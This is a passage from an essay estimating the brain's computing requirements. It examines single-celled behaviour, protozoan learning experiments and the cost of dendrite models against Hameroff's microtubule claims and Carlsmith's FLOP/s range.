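The model has gaps. Elices and colleagues inferred the calcium concentration rather than measuring it, had limited data on how calcium controls turning, and used generic stimuli. They also left out some behaviour that depends on the cell's recent history. For example, in a narrow tube with a dead end, a real paramecium makes short avoiding reactions for about a minute, then suddenly swims several millimetres backwards. Something in the cell must change slowly during that minute. Adding one slowly changing variable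 to the model might be enough to represent it, and would take very little extra computation.

The model has four main variables for voltage, ion channels and calcium, plus the cell's position and orientation. It would need about 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s, assuming about 300 FLOPs per update and 10,000 updates per second. A neuron modelled with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations needs about 10^6 FLOP/s.

A much more detailed model would still fall far short of Hameroff's count. If it represented each of 4,000 cilia and calculated how each one pushes on every other through the water, it would have to handle 16 million pairs. At 20 FLOPs per pair and 1,000 updates per second, that takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, some 30,000 times less than 10^16. Most of that arithmetic would describe the movement of water rather than anything inside the cell.

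### How Euplotes walks

The best evidence that microtubules can control behaviour comes from *Euplotes*, a relative of *Paramecium* that walks across surfaces. *Euplotes eurystomus* has 14 leg-like appendages called cirri, each a bundle of cilia. Its coordination so impressed biologists in the early 20th century that they proposed it had a rudimentary nervous system, made of the fibres that run into the cell from the base of each cirrus. These fibres are bundles of microtubules.

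For *A unicellular walker controlled by a microtubule-based finite-state machine* (2022), Larson, Garbus and colleagues filmed 13 cells at 33 frames per second as they walked in straight lines. In each of 2,343 frames, they recorded whether each of the cell's 14 cirri was moving or still. That allows 2^14, or 16,384, combinations, which they reduced to 32 "gait states" by grouping similar ones. They counted 1,423 changes between states in 77 seconds of film.

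The walk isn't random, though it lacks the regular rhythm of an insect's. Of the 1,024 types of transition considered possible, only 322 occurred, and only 173 occurred more than once. Some transitions happened much more often in one direction than in the other, including three that form a loop from state 2 to 3 to 17 and back to 2. At equilibrium each transition would happen as often as its reverse, so the cell must use energy to drive the loop. The next state also depended partly on states before the current one, so the system has some memory.

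Larson and colleagues compare this to a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. In *Euplotes* the rules are probabilistic. They suggest that the loop builds up tension in some of the cirri, and that the cell moves forward when those cirri later come free of the surface.

Researchers simulated a cell to test whether the order of the states matters. Its moving cirri pushed it forward, while its stationary cirri held it back like springs. With the sequences recorded from real cells, the simulated cell walked in a straight line. When they shuffled the states, its path became less straight. When the cirri moved at random with the same average activity, it travelled more slowly.

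### What the microtubule fibres do

Larson and colleagues then shortened the fibres with nocodazole, a drug that prevents microtubules from assembling. The cells walked as fast as before, but in curves. The one-way loop disappeared, and a measure of how strongly the transitions favoured one direction fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Paclitaxel, which stabilises microtubules, made the paths less convoluted. Drugs that act on actin did not affect movement.

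In another experiment, they cut cells in two with fine needles, which severed the fibres from the five rear cirri. The front part began walking again after a day, but in circles. Cells they wounded but did not cut in two walked normally.

After nocodazole or cutting, the cirri moved more in step, and the movements of the rest could be predicted better from the movement of one. The intact fibres therefore seem to hold some cirri still while others move. Larson and colleagues think the fibres do this through tension, but they haven't measured the tension or shown how it would stop a cirrus from moving. Pairs of cirri joined by fibres didn't generally move more alike than unconnected pairs, although being close together did make a difference.

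Echternach cites the same study as evidence that microtubules carry information, but describes it differently. In Echternach's account, the researchers cut individual fibres with a laser, and nocodazole made it harder to predict one cirrus's movements from another's. Larson and colleagues cut whole cells with needles, and found that nocodazole made this prediction easier. A decrease in predictability would suggest that fibres pass on signals that make cirri move together, while an increase suggests that they keep cirri from moving at the same time.

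Membrane voltage also controls part of the walk. In *Bioelectric control of locomotor gaits in the walking ciliate Euplotes*, Laeverenz-Schlogelhofer and Wan (2024) recorded the voltage of walking cells during side-stepping turns, when the cell darts backwards and changes direction. Rapid rises in voltage controlled these turns, and the front and back cirri responded differently. In *Rhythmic spontaneous depolarizations determine a slow-and-fast rhythm in walking*, Lueken, Krüppel and Ricci (1996) linked spontaneous voltage changes in a marine species to a rhythm of slowing down and speeding up about 1.3 times a second.

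Other cells may also coordinate their movements through the cytoskeleton. *Synchrony and symmetry-breaking in active flagellar coordination* reports that some single-celled algae change gait faster than passive mechanical forces would allow. It attributes this to active signalling and suggests that parts of the cytoskeleton may generate their own rhythms.

### Five bits and the cost of a walk

Naming one of 32 gait states takes five bits. *Euplotes* changed state about 18 times a second, so a record of the states would need at most about 92 bits per second. Even the original record, which tracked 14 cirri at 33 frames per second, needs only 462 bits per second at one bit per cirrus per frame.

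A large computation can produce a small output. A chess program can perform billions of operations to choose a move that takes only a few bits to record. So a better test than output size is how much computation a model would need to generate a similar walk.

Such a model could choose each state from a table of 32 × 32 transition probabilities, then calculate the forces from 14 cirri. Also using the previous state would enlarge the table to 32,768 entries but add almost no arithmetic. With about 20 FLOPs per cirrus and 33 updates per second, the model would need roughly 10^4 FLOP/s. Adding a model of the membrane for the side-stepping turns would raise the total to a few million FLOP/s. Even this larger model would leave out other behaviour, such as catching prey.

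This estimate assumes that only the state of the whole fibre matters. A fibre may contain millions of tubulins, but if it influences a cirrus by pulling on it, the model needs to include the tension, not the state of each tubulin. UCSF's *Single-Celled Organism Uses Internal ‘Computer’ to Walk* (2022) compares the fibres to a Strandbeest, a walking sculpture whose linked parts allow only certain movements. Wallace Marshall, who led the study, calls the system "like a rudimentary computer" and says that it follows principles used in early mechanical computers. *Euplotes* therefore supports Hameroff's view that microtubules can help to process information, but not his count, which treats every tubulin as a switch.

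### How Physarum finds short paths

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, and it can spread over many centimetres as a network of tubes. *New insights on the Dynamic Cellular Metabolism* (2015) cites its behaviour in mazes as a well-known case of information processing in a cell. In an experiment that Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues published in 2000, the organism filled a maze that had food at two points. It then withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes, and left a tube along the shortest path between the food sources.

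Contractions driven by actin and myosin, the proteins that power muscle, push fluid back and forth through the tubes. A tube that carries more fluid grows wider, while one that carries little shrinks. Atsushi Tero, Ryo Kobayashi and Nakagaki described this with two equations in 2007. The first gives the flow Q through a tube:

Q = D·Δp / L

Here L is the tube's length, Δp is the difference in pressure between its ends, and D is its conductivity, which increases steeply with its width. In the simplest version, the second equation says how the conductivity changes:

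dD/dt = |Q| − D

The flow widens the tube, and the last term makes an unused tube shrink. Time is in units that make the rate of shrinking equal to one.

Suppose that two tubes, one short and one long, connect the same two food sources. The pressure difference is the same for both. Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing by D gives the proportional rate at which each tube grows:

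(1/D)·dD/dt = Δp/L − 1

This rate is always higher for the shorter tube. Even if the longer tube starts out wider, the shorter one eventually carries all the flow, without any part of the organism needing to measure or compare the routes. Once the shorter tube carries all the flow, it no longer changes, so Δp must equal its length. If the tubes are 10 and 12 centimetres long, the longer one then shrinks at a rate of 1 − 10/12, or a sixth of the rate for a tube with no flow. The closer the two lengths are, the longer the process takes.

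According to *New insights on the Dynamic Cellular Metabolism*, Tomoyuki Miyaji and Isamu Ohnishi showed in 2008 that the shortest path in the maze is a mathematically rigorous solution. Their proof concerns the equations, and living cells are less predictable. *When the path is never shortest* (2017) calls itself a "reality check" on claims that organisms compute shortest paths. It also reports a test of *Paramecium* in which single cells had ten minutes to get out of small labyrinths with an attractive chemical at the exit.

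A model of *Physarum* in a maze with 100 junctions has to solve 100 linked equations for the pressures at each update, which takes about 700,000 FLOPs with standard methods. The tubes change over minutes or hours, so one update per second is more than enough, and the model needs a little under 10^6 FLOP/s. An ordinary path-finding program that only finds the shortest route needs a few thousand steps in total.

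### Where the argument from protozoa fails

| Organism and behaviour | What controls the behaviour | What microtubules do | Rough cost of a model, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* climbing a gradient | Receptors and methyl groups | It has none | 10^4 |
| *Paramecium* avoiding obstacles | Membrane voltage and calcium | Bend the cilia | 3 × 10^6 |
| *Euplotes* walking in a straight line | Microtubule fibres, with some control by the membrane | Link the cirri | 10^4 |
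| *Physarum* finding a short path | Flow through tubes | No role in the model | 10^6 |

Hameroff's argument fails at its fourth step, where he concludes from the absence of synapses that microtubules do the processing. Receptors, ion channels and fluid flow can all connect a stimulus to a useful movement. Microtubules do help control *Euplotes*, but as fibres that affect 14 appendages about 18 times a second.

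The computing requirements in the table are estimates for simplified models, each of which covers only part of what the organism does. Even if the estimates are a thousand times too low, the actual requirements would still be millions of times below 10^16. None of the models includes learning, which experimenters have reported in *Paramecium* and its relative *Stentor*.

Hameroff is right that a cell can process information without synapses. *E. coli* stores a record of recent concentrations and uses it to choose when to turn, which is computation by any ordinary definition. Neurons have much of the same machinery as *Paramecium*, including related calcium channels and calmodulin, so we have no reason to assume that they process less information internally than a protozoan. Neurons don't have to find food or avoid predators, but a large neuron is electrically more complex than *Paramecium*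 because its voltage varies from branch to branch.

If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons needed as much computation as the model paramecium, the total would be 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is three times the top of Carlsmith's range. Hameroff attributes 10^27 operations per second to microtubules, which is about three billion times more than this total.

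## What learning in single cells shows

Hameroff's argument from protozoa also relies on the claim that they learn. A cell that learns has to keep some record of its past for much longer than the few seconds that *E. coli* remembers. If it can do this without synapses, then neurons, which have much of the same chemistry, might also store memories outside their synapses. A count of synapses would miss those memories. Experimenters have looked for learning in single cells for more than a century, and have found good evidence for its simplest form and disputed evidence for the form that Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs.

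### Three kinds of learning and the controls they need

Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated, harmless stimulus, followed by recovery when the stimulus stops. The main alternative explanation for the decline is fatigue, because a cell that has contracted many times may be unable to contract again. A tired cell also recovers after a rest, so to rule out fatigue, the experimenter has to show that a stronger or different stimulus still produces a full response.

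In sensitisation, a strong or harmful stimulus makes the subject respond more to other stimuli as well. A cell that has received an electric shock might react to a touch it would otherwise ignore. The experimenter must check that the shock changed the cell and not the water around it.

Associative learning means learning that one stimulus predicts another. Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at a signal that had regularly come before food. To show this in a cell, an experimenter needs to compare the trained group with one group that receives only the first stimulus and another that receives only the second. The most important comparison is with a third group that receives both stimuli equally often but at unrelated times, which the psychologist Robert Rescorla called the truly random control. If this group responds as strongly as the trained group, the cause is sensitisation or a change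 in the surroundings, because the control cells lacked only the pairing.

### Gelber's wire

In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tested whether *Paramecium aurelia* could learn to approach a wire that had carried food. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes her experiments and argues that biologists dismissed them too quickly.

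Gelber coated a wire with bacteria and dipped it into the culture for 15 seconds at a time. After a series of these trials, she dipped in a clean wire and counted more cells clinging to it than before the training or in an untrained group. In a second experiment, she trained other cells with the clean wire alone, and they showed no sign of learning.

She then varied the conditions. The cells did not approach the wire in the dark. They still responded three hours after training if she had spaced out the trials, but not if she had run them close together. In later work the effect lasted up to 12 hours, long enough for a paramecium to divide.

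Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the wire had left bacteria behind. He found many in samples taken near the wire after training, and few further away. Paramecia are drawn to the acidity around bacteria, so they could have gathered at the wire without any learning. Gelber's control with a clean wire doesn't rule this out, because those cells never received bacteria.

Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used bacterial concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. She also used a design that kept the food off the wire. According to *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (2021), she put a drop of bacteria at the edge of the container and a clean wire in the middle, and gave a control group the food without the wire. Gershman and colleagues report that the wire and food together drew a greater response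 than food alone.

In 1958, Katz and Deterline reproduced Gelber's basic result, but the response to the wire disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial. They concluded that stirring had dispersed the leftover bacteria. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that stirring spread the food everywhere, which taught the cells that the wire no longer predicted it. Animals do stop responding to a signal when food becomes just as common without it.

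The leftover bacteria seem the simpler explanation, since one bout of stirring gave the cells little chance to learn a new relationship. The result in the dark counts against this explanation, because a chemical trail should attract paramecia with or without light, though darkness may have changed their behaviour in other ways. Moving trained cells into fresh fluid before testing them with a new wire would distinguish between the two explanations. Gershman and colleagues find Gelber's demonstration convincing. Her experiments are better than their reputation, but the residue remains a serious objection.

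Expectations affected how biologists judged the dispute. Gershman told The Scientist that the criticism stuck "because it fit with people's predisposition" to doubt that single cells learn. Sympathy can also mislead. James McConnell, one of the few reviewers to take Gelber's side, had reported conditioning in flatworms. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes failed attempts to reproduce such conditioning with historical and newer methods. In one test, 18 worms received weak ultraviolet light paired with a shock, and their responses to the light did not increase over five blocks of training.

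### Hennessey's vibration experiment

In 1979, Todd Hennessey and colleagues trained paramecia to avoid a vibration that came before an electric shock. Earlier experiments with shock or heat had given inconsistent results, and critics had suggested that the treatment altered the chemistry of the water. As Gershman and colleagues point out, Hennessey's team included a truly random control. The control cells also received shocks but did not learn to avoid the vibration, so neither sensitisation nor a chemical by-product of the shocks easily explains the difference. The trained cells retained the response for up to 24 hours.

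This makes Hennessey's experiment stronger evidence of association than Gelber's wire experiment. But it doesn't show what changed inside the cell, and other methods of training paramecia have proved misleading. In early 20th-century experiments, paramecia confined in a narrow tube got faster at turning round or escaping, and some psychologists concluded that they had learned that escape brings relief. In 1994, Hinkle and Wood tested *Stentor*, a relative of *Paramecium*, in upright tubes and found that the cells swam downwards more and more often even when the exit was at the top.

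### Jennings's sequence of responses

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell, about a millimetre long in some species, that anchors itself to a surface and filters food from the water. In 1906 Herbert Jennings reported that *Stentor roeseli* responds to repeated irritation in stages. It first bends away, then changes the beat of its cilia, then contracts. If the irritation continues, it detaches and swims off. Because the same stimulus produces different responses, something inside the cell must have changed. Jennings took care to rule out fatigue as the explanation.

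In 1967 two psychologists reported that they could not reproduce the sequence, and most experts dropped the subject. They had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims more. In 2019 Joseph Dexter and colleagues repeated the work with the original species, using video and a fine instrument to deliver the irritant. Individual cells varied widely, but the responses tended to come in the order Jennings had described. Wallace Marshall, who led the *Euplotes* study, commented in Williams's *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions* that a single cell can have several responses and "choose among them in a defined order".

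Once a cell had contracted, its choice between contracting again and detaching was consistent with a fair coin toss. If so, a cell contracts twice on average before it detaches, and it doesn't need to count its contractions. To follow the whole sequence, it only needs to store which of about four stages it has reached, which takes two bits. Dexter and colleagues distinguished this behaviour from both habituation and conditioning. It is closer to a fixed programme that irritation advances than to learning about a particular stimulus.

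### How Stentor learns to ignore a tap

*Stentor coeruleus* provides the best evidence of learning in a single cell. It contracts into a ball when something taps its dish, and it can't feed until it stretches out again, so it benefits from ignoring harmless taps. In 1969, David Wood showed that its response to repeated taps declines and recovers after a rest. Two findings count against fatigue as the cause: the decline depended on how many taps the cell had received, not on how often it had contracted, and a strong tap still made a habituated cell contract.

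Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, found that each cell changes in a single step, from usually contracting when tapped to usually not contracting. The average response of a group falls gradually because different cells switch at different times.

The molecular evidence also comes from Marshall's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with drugs that block the production of new proteins. The team expected the drugs to prevent learning, as they do in many animals, but the treated cells habituated faster and remembered for longer. This suggests that the cell forms the memory by changing proteins it already has, and needs new ones to forget.

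To find out which proteins were involved, the team measured how gene activity and protein levels changed as cells learned and forgot. The candidates included proteins that bind calcium, enzymes that remove phosphate groups, and relatives of CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups when calcium levels rise. *Learning Without a Brain*, a thesis on the same work, reports three tests of this lead:

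- Extra calcium in the water improved learning.
- Drugs that block the attachment or removal of phosphate groups impaired learning.
- KN-93, a drug that inhibits CaMKII, made habituation both slower and less complete.

In the proposed mechanism, as UCSF summarises it, a tap lets calcium into the cell, the calcium activates CaMKII, and CaMKII tags certain proteins with phosphate. These proteins may include the touch receptors in the cell's membrane, which would then respond less to the next tap.

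The evidence for calcium and phosphate tags is stronger than the evidence for CaMKII. KN-93 also blocks voltage-gated calcium channels, so it might impair learning by keeping calcium out of the cell. Removing the CaMKII genes, or altering the sites the enzyme tags, would be a more specific test. The researchers also haven't established how the cell stores the memory.

When a trained *Stentor* divides, its daughter cells inherit the memory. Whatever stores the memory must therefore be spread through the cell or copied by the cell. Receptors scattered over the whole membrane would fit, since each daughter would receive a share.

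Craddock, Tuszynski and Hameroff proposed that CaMKII writes memories onto tubulins, but in *Stentor* the evidence points to receptors in the membrane. The drugs in these tests don't target microtubules, so the results neither support nor rule out a role for microtubules.

### Habituation with one variable

Habituation can require very little computation. In *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) derive a minimal model from the requirements that responses to a repeated stimulus decline and that they recover when it stops. The model has one memory variable, x, which rises with each stimulus and fades between stimuli.

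For taps at regular intervals, the model reduces to two lines. If x is the memory just before one tap, its value just before the next is

x_next = (x + b)·e^(−T/τ)

where b is the amount that a tap adds, T is the time between taps and τ determines how slowly the memory fades. The strength of the response, as a fraction of the response to the first tap, is

p = 1 / (1 + x²)

The second line is needed because a system that only adds up the effects of its inputs can't habituate. Its response to the second tap would be a full new response plus whatever remained of the first. If responses can't be negative, that total can't be smaller than the first response.

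Measurements from *Stentor* can supply values for b and τ. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, researchers at Harvard gave cells 60 taps, let them rest and then gave them 60 more. They varied the interval between taps and the length of the rest, and recorded 100 cells under each of 12 combinations. With one tap a minute, a typical cell's response halved after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the response had recovered to about 70% of its original level.

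Setting b = 0.105 and τ = 40 minutes comes close to both figures. In the model, the response falls to 81% after 5 taps, 50% after 11 and 9% after 60, then returns to 65% after an hour. With two adjustable numbers and two measurements, a good fit is no surprise. The other tapping rates are a proper test, because the values of b and τ stay the same:

| | One tap per minute | One every 2 minutes | One every 3 minutes |
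|---|---|---|---|
| Taps needed to halve the response, measured | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Taps needed to halve the response, model | 11 | 13 | 18 |
| Response after an hour's rest, measured | 70% | 47% | 33% |
| Response after an hour's rest, model | 65% | 83% | 91% |

Real cells recover fastest after frequent taps, but the model recovers slowest, because frequent taps build up the most memory, which takes longest to fade. Smart and colleagues show that adding a second, slower memory can reverse this order if the first memory controls how much of the signal reaches the second. During frequent taps the first memory stays high and blocks most of the signal, so the slow memory builds up less and the cell recovers sooner.

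Another sign of a slow memory in the Harvard data is that cells halved their response in 36% fewer taps in the second series, after an hour's rest, than in the first. One reviewer of the paper had suspected that earlier reports of this effect reflected incomplete recovery. To check, the Harvard team compared how fast the response was falling when it had reached the same level in both series. The speeds differed, which convinced the reviewer, because the cells must have retained something that could not be seen from the response level alone.

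Each tap in the one-variable model takes five FLOPs: two additions, two multiplications and a division. Adding a second variable and a random draw to decide whether the cell contracts might bring the total to 20. At one tap a minute, the model would need about a third of a FLOP per second. Even if a computer updated it a thousand times a second, it would need 2 × 10^4 FLOP/s, one 500-billionth of the 10^16 operations per second that Hameroff attributes to each cell. A steeper formula for p, to match the abrupt switch in individual cells, would add a few multiplications.

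A real *Stentor* may use many more than two variables, and the model doesn't represent its chemistry. But much simpler systems can habituate. Smart and colleagues describe a circuit with a resistor, a capacitor and diodes that habituates to voltage pulses. *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents minimal gene circuits for habituation, sensitisation and the advantage of spaced training.

### Association in Stentor

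In 2026, Gershman and colleagues at Harvard reported associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, they gave cells a weak tap, which makes few of them contract, and then a strong tap one second later. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a cell takes to stretch out again.

The number of cells that contracted at the weak tap rose over the first ten or so pairs of taps and then fell. In Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, Gershman says that weak taps alone do not produce this rise and fall. The researchers conclude that the cells had linked the weak tap to the strong one. The later decline could be habituation, if the cells also came to treat the strong tap as harmless.

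The comparison with weak taps alone shows that the strong taps matter, but it doesn't show that their timing matters. Strong taps might sensitise the cells to any touch, especially since both stimuli are taps and probably act on the same receptors. A truly random control, with the same numbers of weak and strong taps at unrelated times, would distinguish association from sensitisation. Neither Refractor nor Rambler mentions such a control.

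If the result does hold up, association would still require little computation. Suppose that a weak tap leaves a trace c, which fades over a few seconds, and that a strong tap has strength s. A third variable, w, could store the association by growing in proportion to their product:

change in w = k·c·s

Here k sets the speed of learning. If the strong tap comes a second after the weak one, c is still high and w grows. If the strong tap comes much later, c has faded and w barely changes. Adding w to the cell's response to a weak tap then produces the conditioned contraction. The whole rule adds perhaps ten FLOPs for each pair of taps.

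A chemical reaction can perform the multiplication if it needs two molecules at once, one produced by each stimulus. *Associative learning in biochemical networks* (Ghandi and Ashkenasy) describes a model of this general kind, in which a chemical network stays changed after two growth factors arrive together. The model shows that chemistry can associate two signals, but not that *Stentor* does so.

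### Spaced training in human kidney cells

Some of the chemistry that supports memory in animals also works in human cells outside the nervous system. Students remember more when they space out their studying than when they cram, and Gelber had reported a similar advantage for spaced trials in *Paramecium*. In 2024, Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University looked for this effect in cultured human cells, including a line derived from kidney tissue.

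The researchers gave the cells pulses of chemicals that activate the same signalling enzymes as some of the brain's neurotransmitters. As a stand-in for memory, they measured the activity of an added gene that makes a light-producing protein. CREB, a protein that helps neurons form lasting memories, controlled this gene. Four spaced pulses produced a stronger and longer-lasting response than one continuous pulse. When they blocked CREB, or an enzyme called ERK that acts before it, spacing no longer made a difference.

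The experiment shows that a cell's signalling network can respond to the timing of its inputs over minutes, and retain the effect for hours, without help from other cells. The kidney cells did not learn to do anything, and the glow measures gene activity rather than behaviour.

In 1990, McFadden and Koshland found something closer to habituation in PC12 cells, which come from a tumour of a rat's adrenal gland and resemble neurons in some ways. The cells released less norepinephrine, a signalling chemical, with each repeated pulse of a stimulant. PC12 cells are not independent organisms, so the result suggests that cells keep this ability even when they are part of a body.

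### Whether neurons have learning machinery that synapse counts miss

These experiments show that learning doesn't require a network of neurons. The work on *Stentor* establishes this beyond reasonable doubt for habituation. Hennessey's experiment and the new work on *Stentor* make it plausible for association, but those results need replication with full controls. Even if association is confirmed, we would learn little about the computing power of cells, because these behaviours need only a few stored numbers and some simple rules for changing them.

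Gershman and colleagues make an evolutionary case for a bolder conclusion, that neurons must hold more learning machinery than a count of synapses would capture. Single-celled organisms existed for over a billion years before multicellular ones. If they evolved a way to store memories in molecules, their descendants might well have kept it. Ciliates, the group that includes *Paramecium* and *Stentor*, have molecules related to many of those that animals use in learning, including several enzymes that attach phosphate groups. Gershman and colleagues call this argument speculative, and the established view is that molecular changes inside a neuron mainly help it alter its synapses.

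The CaMKII findings fit the established view at least as well. In animals, CaMKII helps strengthen synapses by changing how receptors on the neuron's surface respond. If *Stentor* uses a related enzyme to adjust its touch receptors, evolution may have adapted an old cellular mechanism to work at synapses. A model that includes changes in synaptic strength already includes the mechanism's effect, so modelling the mechanism separately would count that effect twice.

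Neurons could still have further memory variables that belong to the whole cell. Their cost depends on how many there are and how often they change. Suppose that every neuron had 1,000 of them, each needing 10 FLOPs per update and one update per second:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 variables × 10 FLOPs × 1 update per second = 10^15 FLOP/s

This equals the amount Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough for the whole brain, so adding it would double that estimate but leave his range unchanged. *Stentor*'s memory changes over minutes, and at one update per minute the extra computation would be about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

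A neuron would need a far larger internal memory, or one that changed much faster and affected its spikes, to add much more than this. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) proposes a large role for molecules inside neurons, but learning in protozoa can't establish it. Nothing that *Stentor* or *Paramecium* has learned in these experiments requires more than a few bytes of memory.

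## Dendrites, synaptic chemistry and molecular memory in neurons

*Stentor* can learn with a few bytes of memory, but a cortical neuron receives thousands of incoming signals. It does more than add them up. Its dendrites produce electrical spikes of their own, and chemical reactions at its synapses help determine what it learns. Both processes have far better experimental support than computation in microtubules. A more speculative proposal is that neurons also store memories in molecules such as RNA.

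### How dendrites combine signals

Signals in a dendrite affect one another on their way to the cell body. The simplest models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry each signal separately to the cell body, where the signals add up. If two synapses are close together on a thin branch, activity at one can raise the local voltage so much that fewer ions flow in at the other. Their combined effect is then smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

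Neighbouring synapses can also reinforce each other. Many have NMDA receptors, ion channels that open only when the neurotransmitter glutamate has bound to them and the local voltage is already raised. If enough nearby synapses receive signals at about the same time, the voltage rises and NMDA receptors open. The ions that flow in raise the voltage further, and the branch produces its own spike. The same signals scattered across the whole dendritic tree might not produce one, so the neuron can respond differently to two input patterns with the same total.

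Dendritic spikes seem to be common in living animals. Carlsmith cites recordings in which dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported an unusual kind of dendritic spike in slices of human cortex removed during surgery. It was strongest when the input just crossed the threshold and weaker when the input was larger. A branch with this property could compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A conventional artificial network needs at least two layers to do this.

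A two-layer calculation can still take little compute. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used small networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type in the cortex. A single layer explained 82% of the variance in the simulated cell's output, and a second layer raised this to 94%. Some complex dendritic processes may even amount to simple arithmetic. In locusts, the dendrites and cell body of one neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seem to use logarithms to perform a multiplication, which a computer can do in one FLOP.

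### A seven-layer network for one neuron

The main evidence that dendrites take a lot of computation to model comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (preprint 2019, published in *Neuron* in 2021). They took a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron in layer 5 of the rat cortex, sent it random spikes through 1,278 input channels, and recorded its voltage and outgoing spikes. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the output from the input, millisecond by millisecond.

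Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from NMDA receptors, which let neighbouring synapses reinforce each other.

Carlsmith worked out the cost of the large network. Every millisecond, its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 channels, and six more layers process the results:

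1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × (128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 10^7 multiplications per millisecond

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. All 10^11 neurons together need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the amount Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough.

He treats this as a sign of possible hidden complexity but doesn't give it much weight. The network's size shows how hard the neuron is for one kind of network to imitate. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might do as well, and released their data so that others could look for one. A system that is hard to predict also doesn't necessarily do useful computing. For example, a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it.

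Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this more directly by teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task that the seven-layer network can learn, such as classifying handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. If it could, simple models of neurons would be missing an ability that matters for real tasks.

### Smaller models of the same neuron

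Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the released data to find a much smaller model. They suspected that the seven-layer network was large because its design suited the problem badly. It keeps no running memory, so at every step it has to process a stretch of recent input again. Their own model, the ELM neuron, keeps about 20 memory values that fade at different rates. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer takes in the current inputs and memories and calculates an adjustment Δm to each memory m:

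m_new = κ·m + λ(1 − κ)·Δm, where κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the length of the time step, τ determines how slowly the memory fades, and λ scales the adjustments. A weighted sum of the memories then gives the probability that the neuron fires.

Both teams measured how often a model gave a higher firing probability to a millisecond in which the simulated neuron fired than to one in which it didn't. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed 0.991 as good enough. A standard model without dendrites scored 0.912. The ELM neuron passed 0.991 with about 53,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 10 million in the seven-layer network.

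A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs, as if they shared a dendritic branch, and sends only the branch totals to the small network. It passed the threshold with 8,104 parameters, and a version with 5,329 also passed.

Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, so the parameter count gives an approximate figure for each model's computation. For comparison, Spieler and colleagues trained the LSTM in the table, a standard machine-learning network with a running memory.

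| Model of the simulated neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

Better-chosen models of the same neuron thus reduced the estimate almost 2,000-fold. The detailed simulation that all of them imitate takes even more computation. Carlsmith very loosely estimates that running it for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^24 FLOP/s, a million times as much as the smallest Branch-ELM.

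The smallest model could probably run on less. It has 45 branches, 30 hidden units and 15 memories. Because each branch simply adds up its inputs, a program could update a branch total when a spike arrives and skip the idle synapses. What remains for every millisecond is the small network:

(45 + 15) × 30 + 30 × 15 = 2,250 multiplications, and about as many additions

This comes to about 4.5 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 5 × 10^17 for 10^11 neurons.

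Multiplying by 10^11 also assumes that every neuron is as complicated as a large pyramidal cell. Most are much simpler. In a 2015 blog post comparing the brain with deep learning, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers notes that about 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum. These cells are tiny, with about four dendrites and 15 incoming synapses each. Only about a quarter of all neurons are in the cerebrum, where the pyramidal cells are. If only those 2 × 10^10 neurons needed the small network, the total would be about 10^17 FLOP/s.

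The cerebellum also has about 100 million Purkinje cells, which are far larger than pyramidal cells and have around 100,000 synapses each. Even if a Purkinje cell needed 100 times as much computation as a pyramidal cell, together they would add only about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The total for the brain's dendrites would then be near the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, instead of four orders of magnitude above it.

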